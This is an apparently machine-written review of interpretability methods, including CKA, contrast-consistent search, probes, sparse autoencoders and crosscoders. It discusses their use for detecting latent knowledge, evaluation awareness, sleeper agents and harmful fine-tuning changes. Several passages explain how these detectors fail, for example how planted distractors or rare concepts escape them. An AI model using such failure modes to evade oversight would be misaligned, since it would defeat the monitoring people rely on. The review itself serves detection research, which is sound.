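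Much of the low-variance activity is noise, so ignoring variance altogether would not solve the problem. Interventions such as reversing a feature can confirm that the network uses it, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a feature that those methods miss. A strong change to one feature can also override the contribution of another and make the first look like the only cause.

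Neuroscientists face a related difficulty when they judge a model by how well it predicts brain activity. They often assume that no model can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's brain activity does, and they call this limit the noise ceiling. But a network trained only on easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than those networks matched each other, even though it could not do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a model could reach the noise ceiling and still lack important parts of the computation, if different people represent those parts in incompatible ways.

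### A few images that make layers look alike

In image networks, a few inputs can dominate a comparison much as a few tokens with massive activations dominate PC1. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied very deep or wide ResNets trained on relatively small image datasets. Earlier work had found that long runs of consecutive layers in such networks seemed to have almost identical representations. These runs appear as large blocks on a chart of the similarity between every pair of layers. But the blocks seemed to have little in common across two networks that differed only in their random seed.

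The similarity index behind these charts is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. At each layer, one subtracts the mean activation and calculates the inner product for every pair of inputs. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the results for inputs i and j at two layers, linear CKA is

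CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each input with itself. The result is 1 if the two sets of inner products are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Long activations dominate this index. An activation's inner product with itself is its squared length, and the formula squares that value again. An activation ten times as long as another therefore adds 10,000 times as much to Σ Kᵢⱼ² through its diagonal term, Kᵢᵢ².

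Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have activations of length 20, all in the same direction. The other 990 have length 1 and are spread evenly over 100 other directions. PC1 then accounts for 80% of the variance but over 99.9% of Σ Kᵢⱼ². Two layers that represent the 10 images in the same way have a CKA of about 0.999, even if their representations of the other 990 are unrelated. If a different set of 10 images has long activations in the second layer, CKA is close to zero, even if the remaining 980 images have identical representations in both layers.

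This is close to what Nguyen and colleagues found. In layers inside a block, most images had small scores on PC1, but a few had scores orders of magnitude larger than the median. Nguyen and colleagues call these dominant images dominant datapoints. Their activation vectors were also unusually long, and the same images were dominant throughout the block. In one network they had blue backgrounds, and in an identical network trained from another seed they had white ones. In a network trained on microscope images of tissue, they had clear pink backgrounds.

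To test whether the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each dominant image with a plain image in the colour of its top left pixel. The plain images produced even longer activations than the originals. In the network with blue dominant images, plain blue had this effect, but plain white had much less effect.

The blocks disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10% of the images from the comparison. This happened in all three training runs they examined of a 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. So CKA had made the layers look more alike than they were for most images. It probably also made networks trained from different seeds look too different, because their dominant images differed. The corrected comparison covers only the remaining images, so it cannot show how the layers represent the dominant ones.

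Changes to training can also prevent the blocks. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced them. Penalising any layer in which PC1 held more than 20% of the variance eliminated them without lowering accuracy, so the networks did not need the dominant component to classify images well. The study covers large networks trained on small data sets, and Nguyen and colleagues leave language models to later work.

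Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far a single input can lower the CKA between a set of activations and a copy in which that input's point is moved. For 10,000 points with an effective dimensionality of 100, CKA approaches about 0.001 as a point that began at an average distance from the centre moves further and further away. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift, the shift does not affect that layer's output, so two networks can have a CKA near zero and still behave identically.

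CKA can also miss important changes. In an experiment cited by Davari and colleagues, removing low-variance components made probes much less accurate but barely changed CKA. Factors other than a few extreme inputs can also affect CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower it for otherwise identical representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for random data when there are many dimensions and few inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator, so a shortage of inputs is unlikely to explain the blocks they found.

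### Fine classes under coarse labels

Training labels can also create dominant structure in a network's representations. Late in training, the last-layer activations of all training examples with the same label often converge almost to a single point, an effect called neural collapse. This suggests the network has discarded every difference between those examples.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a ResNet using only the five combined labels. The last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

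To measure how much of the original information remained, Yang and colleagues took one pair at a time, reduced its activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on these reconstructed labels. It identified the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. They used the true labels only to decide which cluster corresponded to which class.

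Searching within one pair at a time removed the large differences between pairs, which would otherwise have dominated the analysis. Yang and colleagues also knew that each pair held two classes, and the classes were equally large. Someone looking for a rare subgroup would not know how many groups there were, and the groups would differ in size, so k-means might split the larger group, as in the opening example.

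Fine structure is harder to find when the subclasses are alike. CIFAR-100 groups 100 classes into 20 natural categories. After training on the 20 category labels, the network mixed crabs with lobsters, and bicycles with motorcycles, though it kept the bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues grouped the classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better. The architecture also mattered in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where ResNet and DenseNet networks showed the finer classes but VGG, an older design, did not.

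In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same effect of similarity in larger images. They trained networks on 13 broad categories with four subclasses each, then clustered the activations within each category. Assigning subclasses to categories at random made the subclasses much easier to recover in both VGG and ResNet. This is probably because a network can recognise a natural category by what its members share, but has to learn separate features for subclasses that have little in common.

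The accuracy of linear probes trained on the subclass labels rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while cluster quality went up and down. The layer where probes are most accurate is therefore not always the best one for finding subclasses without labels.

Clusters of this kind can reveal errors that overall accuracy does not show. Nguyen and Kornblith describe earlier work that clustered the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays. The images labelled as showing a collapsed lung included a large cluster of patients with chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that only recognises the drain is useless for diagnosis.

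However, when Nguyen and Kornblith repeated the training, the images grouped together differed greatly between runs, even though the clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well each time.

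## Probes that find the most prominent feature

Clustering without labels can find real groups that are not the ones a researcher wants. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by specifying the feature they wanted through logic instead of examples. They wanted to know whether a model represents a statement as true, even when the model's answer is false. Human labels cannot settle questions that people get wrong, so the researchers relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

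Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so truth is not rare in the data. It can still be hard to find if another feature has more variance.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. The model processes both copies, and CCS records the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ because of the last word and because one statement is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

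A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input.

Suppose the probe's weighted sums for "Are cats mammals?" are 7.2 with "Yes" and −6.4 with "No", and the averages over all questions are 5 and −5. Without normalisation, the probe could reach a loss near zero on every question by detecting only whether the last word is "Yes" or "No". Normalisation subtracts the averages, leaving 2.2 and −1.4, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of about 0.9 (p⁺) and 0.2 (p⁻). The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04,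 so the loss is 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85, so the final answer is "yes".

A probe that gives high values to false statements can have an equally low loss, so CCS doesn't determine whether high values mean true or false. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test labels and kept the more accurate one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used statements joined by "and" to remove this last need for labels.

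CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, averaged 67.2%, and a logistic regression probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. As Burns and colleagues had hoped, CCS did not lose accuracy when they put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. It went from 82.1% to 83.8%, while the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%.

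### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by following any rule that sorts questions into two groups, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If h is 1 for even and 0 for odd, the probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

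They also proved that one can change any probe's answers to match any rule without changing its loss, by replacing each probability p with 1 − p wherever the probe disagrees with the rule. In the cat example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is still 0.01. The proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. In the example, this term is also 0.01 before and after the change.

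The proofs show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. In practice, the activations determine which probe CCS finds.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features in the prompts given to three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and two-cluster k-means, both applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

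In an experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

The distraction did not always work. PCA and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla when the task was to choose the topic of a text from the DBpedia data set. The instruction-trained T5 was also more resistant. In the original T5, every method that didn't use labels was near chance on DBpedia, with or without the extra words, although logistic regression solved the task. This suggests that the answer was separable but not discoverable, in the terms of the opening section, but Farquhar and colleagues measured logistic regression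 on its own training examples, which weakens the evidence.

A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative for each review. The methods that use no labels mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although the instruction-trained T5 showed this only after several repetitions of the opinion. In Chinchilla, the activations formed two groups by Alice's opinion, with smaller groups by sentiment inside each. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the last word matched the word Alice used, rather than anyone's beliefs.

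In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's view. It showed Alice answering topic questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate.

Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the methods that use no labels more accurate with Chinchilla. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

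CCS and PCA also agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone, though PCA does not use consistency. In the original results of Burns and colleagues, PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, with the loss adding little.

### How a shared word gets into the difference

The banana result is puzzling because both statements in a pair end with the same word. A probe that read the word directly might give both statements a probability of 0.9, making its consistency term (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may also have a separate direction for a combination of two features. For example, one direction could have the value +1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed",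 and −1 otherwise.

| Added word | "Positive" statement | "Negative" statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The values in each column average to zero, so the normalisation in CCS leaves them unchanged. The two values in each pair are opposites, as the consistency term requires, and the difference between them shows which word was added.

To remedy this, Laurito and colleagues normalise within clusters. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster these averages, and then normalise the "positive" and "negative" statements separately in each cluster. In a cluster of bananas, every "positive" statement has the value +1, so subtracting the cluster's mean leaves zero. Each pair contains one true and one false statement, so truth cancels out of the pair's average and cannot determine the clusters. Truth should therefore remain after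 normalisation.

They tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy with random words | Accuracy with Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, normalised within clusters | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA, normalised within clusters | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the experiment with Alice's implied dislike of capitalism. The prompt lowered the model's own accuracy on questions about companies from 96% to 39%, but PCA answered all of them correctly and most CCS probes did well too. The unlabelled probes could therefore often find the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, as Burns and colleagues had wanted. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral is too small to represent Alice's bias as prominently as Chinchilla, which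 has ten times as many parameters.

Cluster normalisation did not make the methods less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues found that on a set of true and false claims, PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with an instruction to read claims literally, with or without normalisation. Logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 81% with both prompts, so the instruction probably just made the answer more prominent.

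### Later methods and harder tests

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) recasts CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation behind PCA. It can be solved exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, but the probe can still find the wrong feature.

Another approach searches, without a probe, for a logically consistent set of true and false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested the limits of this approach with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poems.

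Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on less convenient data. On maths problems where a professor endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

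Cluster normalisation barely helped with the professor's opinion, possibly because it depends on its own unlabelled clustering. If the most prominent clusters reflect something else, such as the type of maths problem, each cluster will contain both kinds of opinion and the normalisation won't remove the difference between them. Combining many probes helped only sometimes.

Rarity causes a further problem for CCS. Suppose truth adds 1 to the activation of a true statement and subtracts 1 from that of a false one, and a share r of the proposed answers is correct. Across the statements that an answer is correct, truth then contributes an average of 2r − 1. CCS subtracts this average, which leaves a variance due to truth of 4r(1 − r). This variance is 1 when half the answers are correct, about 0.04 when 99% are, and zero when all are. The same factor r(1 − r) shrinks a rare group's contribution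 to the covariance in the opening section.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The formula only partly explains the results on maths problems. CCS and PCA did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong.

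### Why labels help

A probe trained on labels can ignore a direction with high variance if that direction does not help separate the classes. If two classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance Σ, and their means differ by Δ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, each coordinate's weight is proportional to its difference in means divided by its variance within the classes.

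Suppose someone wants to detect two states of a model, A and B. State A shifts the mean activation by (10, 1, 0), and state B shifts it by (10, 0, 1), so the two shifts have a cosine of 0.99. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 0.1. Dividing each coordinate of the shift by its variance gives probe weights of (0.1, 10, 0) for A and (0.1, 0, 10) for B, which have a cosine of about 0.0001. The large shared shift gets little weight because the first coordinate is noisy.

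In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, each under a made-up alias, with different people in every stage. They recorded the model's activations on a new question about each alias. A logistic regression probe trained on labelled activations from 80% of the aliases could tell whether an alias came from the first or last stage for over 90% of the remaining aliases.

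In a model trained in two stages, the stages overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components, which explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance. The model still held the information, since after some extra training on stage labels it could itself name the right stage for 79.8% of new aliases. In the six-stage model, the plane that held most of the variation between the stage averages accounted for only 1.13% of the variance in the activations. The signal is small compared with ordinary variation, which is spread over many directions here, unlike in the case of massive activations, where a single direction dominates.

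The probe might have detected something simpler, such as longer activation vectors or more confident predictions for recent material. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the two stages on six statistics of the activations at once. They compared this with discarding the same amount of data at random, and matching lowered accuracy more at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on seven measures of the model's output affected the same two positions.

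It is unclear exactly what the probe detects. Training longer on one stage also moved that stage's average towards the "recent" end. After 30 passes through all the data mixed together, a probe could still tell the first and last stages apart with about 63% accuracy, although the model had by then been trained on both equally recently.

### Six self-monitoring states

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for six states in which a model might represent its own situation:

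- whether someone is evaluating it
- how capable it is
- how risky the task is
- how much effort to spend
- how expert its audience is
- whether to answer strictly or explore

For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but opposite framings, such as a warning that someone will score the answer and a remark that a friend is asking casually. They trained a logistic regression probe on each layer and reported the best one.

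They also calculated the difference between the mean activations for the two framings of each state and ran PCA on the six differences. The table compares PC1's share of the variance with the probes' average accuracy (chance is 50%).

| Model | PC1's share of the differences | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91.6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | about 100% |
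| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0% | 74% |

The mean differences thus lay mostly along one direction, while the trained probes' directions were nearly at right angles to each other. The largest absolute cosine between any two probes was 0.25. Li and colleagues interpret PC1 as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and conclude that the probes isolate what is specific to each state. The weights in the example with states A and B show how this could happen.

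Their interpretation of PC1 is doubtful. Both framings add a sentence to the question, so a signal for "modified prompt" would appear in both means and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A few outlier dimensions that react to any change of wording could also produce a dominant PC1.

The right angles between the probes are weak evidence that the states are independent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated noisy directions are also nearly at right angles. Llama-4's probe for audience expertise scored 43%, below chance, yet its cosine with each of the other five probes rounded to 0.00. The accuracies for Llama-4 and Qwen3-235B are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests test sets of about seven examples. The result for Qwen3-30B seems to rest on 80 examples per state, so it is more convincing.

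### Where labels fall short

Labels help less when there are few positive examples, as with the ten labelled points in the opening example. Labels from an easier task can sometimes be used instead. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank the command sequences. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

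Labels can also be confounded, meaning that the two classes differ in something besides the property being labelled. Li and colleagues' framings differ in wording as well as in the state they are meant to produce. In Qwen3-30B, a probe could identify the effort framing perfectly from the first layer, where it may have needed only to recognise phrases such as "answer immediately". The probes transferred to a new set of questions with 81% average accuracy in the Qwen models, but the new prompts used the same framings, so the probes could still have been relying on wording.

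The malware data have a similar flaw. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could partly separate the classes by detecting that model's commands.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), probes trained on labelled concepts can find only concepts researchers were already looking for, and even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases. This makes it hard to build probes for sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears, when researchers don't know the trigger.

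## Rare concepts and small fine-tuning changes that learned dictionaries miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it could reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. But its training loss favours common features, as in the opening example.

Adding one feature to an SAE's dictionary lowers the average squared error by roughly

gain = p × s²

where p is the share of tokens on which the feature is active and s² is the squared error it removes from each of them. Suppose a weak feature is active on one token in 20 and removes an error of length 1, while a strong feature is active on one token in 100,000 and removes an error of length 30. The gains are 0.05 and 0.009, so the weak feature is worth over five times as much. A penalty on feature strength narrows the gap, because it costs weak features proportionally more. With a penalty of 1 per unit of strength, the gains fall to 0.0125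 and 0.0087, and the common feature still comes first.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) write the whole loss as a sum over concepts, where each term is a concept's frequency times the error that remains on it. If all concepts are equally strong, a dictionary too small to cover all of them covers only the most common ones.

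Rarity also slows learning. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average training update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. The paper's method divides out this frequency, which improved the learning of rare features in tests on synthetic data with 16,384 true features and a dictionary of the same size. Faster learning helps less when the dictionary is too small, because the solution with the lowest loss still leaves out the rare features.

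### Dictionary size and concept frequency

The best-known evidence from a large language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

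They then searched for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. In all three SAEs, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

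Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of data needed to train a dictionary to grow in proportion to its number of features, and the computation required is proportional to the product of the two. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would therefore take about 7,000 times as much computation.

The rule has three weaknesses. A feature counted as dead if it never activated on 10 million tokens, so a working feature for a much rarer concept would usually have counted as dead too. Claude's training data were very similar to the SAE's, so Claude itself may represent rare concepts less distinctly. And a concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

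Larger dictionaries include rarer concepts, but they also divide common ones more finely. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Michaud and colleagues considered concepts that take a continuous range of values, such as compass direction, and whose activations might form a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its error by assigning a separate feature to each small arc of the circle. In a simulation where the most common concept could be split this way, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

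Real SAEs may not use up features in this way. When the points in a toy data set also varied in their distance from the centre, the error stopped falling after far fewer features. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real activations.

### Training on a narrower subject

Another option is to make the concept more common in the SAE's training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small set of example texts, called seed data, and retrieve similar texts from a large general collection. They then fine-tune (continue training) an existing SAE on the retrieved texts. If a concept is 1,000 times more common in these texts, the gain from a feature for it is also 1,000 times larger.

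For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of seed data to 13.9 million tokens. Retrieving text by meaning, using embeddings, worked better than retrieving it by keywords. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than one fine-tuned on general text. Training repeatedly on the seed data itself improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics text in another format.

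In the main practical test, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They then removed SAE features connected with gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They built the specialised SAEs from 8 million tokens, which they retrieved using just five seed biographies.

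| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Edited with general SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Edited with specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| General SAEs cut to an eighth of their size | 80.5% | 48.6% |
| Specialised SAEs of that smaller size | 89.6% | 78.8% |
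| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The specialised SAEs raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to 0.5 points when the researchers retrained the classifier after the edit. With the smaller dictionaries, the advantage was about 30 points, as one would expect if limited dictionary size was the problem.

This experiment is weak evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in biographies. The researchers also used labelled, balanced data to decide which features to remove. The results show that specialised SAEs can separate a known concept more cleanly, but they don't test whether these SAEs would help someone discover an unknown one.

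Later studies also support specialisation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that features from SAEs trained on medical text were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Fine-tuning an SAE on a new subject can damage the features it already has, so *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves the first SAE unchanged and trains a second one on the first one's errors in that subject.

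All of these methods require someone to choose the subject. Five biographies were enough to retrieve useful text, so the choice can be fairly broad. A researcher worried about deception could start with a few deceptive conversations. But nobody can supply seed data for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of, and the retrieval step would probably miss examples that don't resemble the seeds.

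### Giving large errors more weight

Even within one subject, the average loss favours the more common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. If Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t is the tilt, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)]

Each training update weights example i by exp(tLᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(tLⱼ) over all examples j. As t approaches zero, the weights become equal and the formula gives the ordinary average.

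Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. With a tilt of 1, the rare example's term is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and the other 999 terms add up to about 2,716, so the rare example gets about 89% of the weight.

| Tilt | Weight of the rare example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 99.998% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion, at which almost only the worst example in each batch affects training. An SAE trained this way on a very small language model had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare tokens, but a slightly higher average error. In the physics SAEs, rare words made up a larger share of the words that had features, though part of this increase could come from covering fewer common words. The features were also broader, which made them easier to describe but less suitable for precise edits.

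The tilted loss gives more weight to any example with a large error, whatever the cause. If garbled text with a loss of 10 replaces one of the 999 ordinary examples in the calculation, and the rare concept has a loss of 5, the garbled text gets about 88% of the weight and the rare concept gets 0.6%. A rare concept that the SAE already reconstructs fairly well from other features gets little extra weight. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that high tilts can also make training unstable and slow.

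The tilt also has no effect until the concept appears in a batch. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears in about one in 244,000 batches of 4,096 tokens. Retrieval can make it appear more often, but that again requires knowing what to retrieve.

### Crosscoders and the shared part of two models

Researchers who don't know what to look for can compare a model with an earlier version of itself, because fine-tuning that introduced an unwanted behaviour should also have changed the model's activations. The usual tool is a crosscoder, an SAE that describes two models with one dictionary. It calculates a single set of feature strengths from both models' activations on the same text, then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions. The models share a feature if its direction is about equally long in both sets, and the feature belongs mainly to one model if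 its direction is long in that model's set and has a length close to zero in the other.

The loss adds the squared errors from both models' reconstructions. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by a length of 1 on one token in 100. A feature for this shift lowers the average loss by 0.01. A feature for an equally common and equally strong concept that is present in both models lowers it by 0.02, because it reduces both errors. If the shared concept has a strength of 3, the reduction is 0.18, which is 18 times that for the shift. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so the active ones tend to be those for shared concepts.

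In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested crosscoders on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every crosscoder design they tried learned these 102 concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design reserves some dictionary features for each model and prevents them from reconstructing the other model's activations. It found more of the 102 concepts than the other designs did, but usually produced more false positives.

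They also compared two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Using their crosscoder, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen. With a standard crosscoder, they found only one broad feature of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This approach could help when no earlier version of a model is available, but two separately trained models will also differ in many harmless ways.

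### Adding a loss on the difference

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, aimed at the smaller changes that come from narrow fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on a single topic or task. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the two models and add a second loss:

‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, z_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and W_ft and W_base hold those features' directions in the two models. The formula leaves out, or masks, the shared features, so they cannot account for any of the difference. In the example above, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shared concept and leaves only the shift.

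Kassem and colleagues also use text in which the difference should be larger. They collect 100,000 answers to general prompts from each model, then run all the answers through both models. By default they also include the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator might not have. Leaving it out changed the results little in the two settings where they tried it.

They tested the method on ten models with known changes:

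- six trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them give harmful answers on other subjects too
- two trained on documents containing a false fact, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas
- one trained to give hints about the word "gold" without revealing it
- one that came to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers

For each model, the researchers took the three reserved features that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned version. They counted a method as successful if adding or subtracting one of these features changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated that feature most strongly matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two standard crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper elsewhere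 lists five successes for one of them. The effect was weakest in the model that preferred cats, where adding the feature to the base model also produced affection for dogs and elephants.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama and found no feature that belonged noticeably more to one copy than to the other. This test is easy to pass because Δ is zero everywhere when the copies are identical. Comparing Llama with a version changed only in harmless ways would better measure how often the method raises false alarms in practice.

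### Simpler comparisons do about as well

Averaging activation differences can reveal a small fine-tuning change without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted, or added it to the model's activations while the model generated text. For a model fine-tuned to prefer cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

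They gave these results to GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. Without the activation differences, it identified the aim in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

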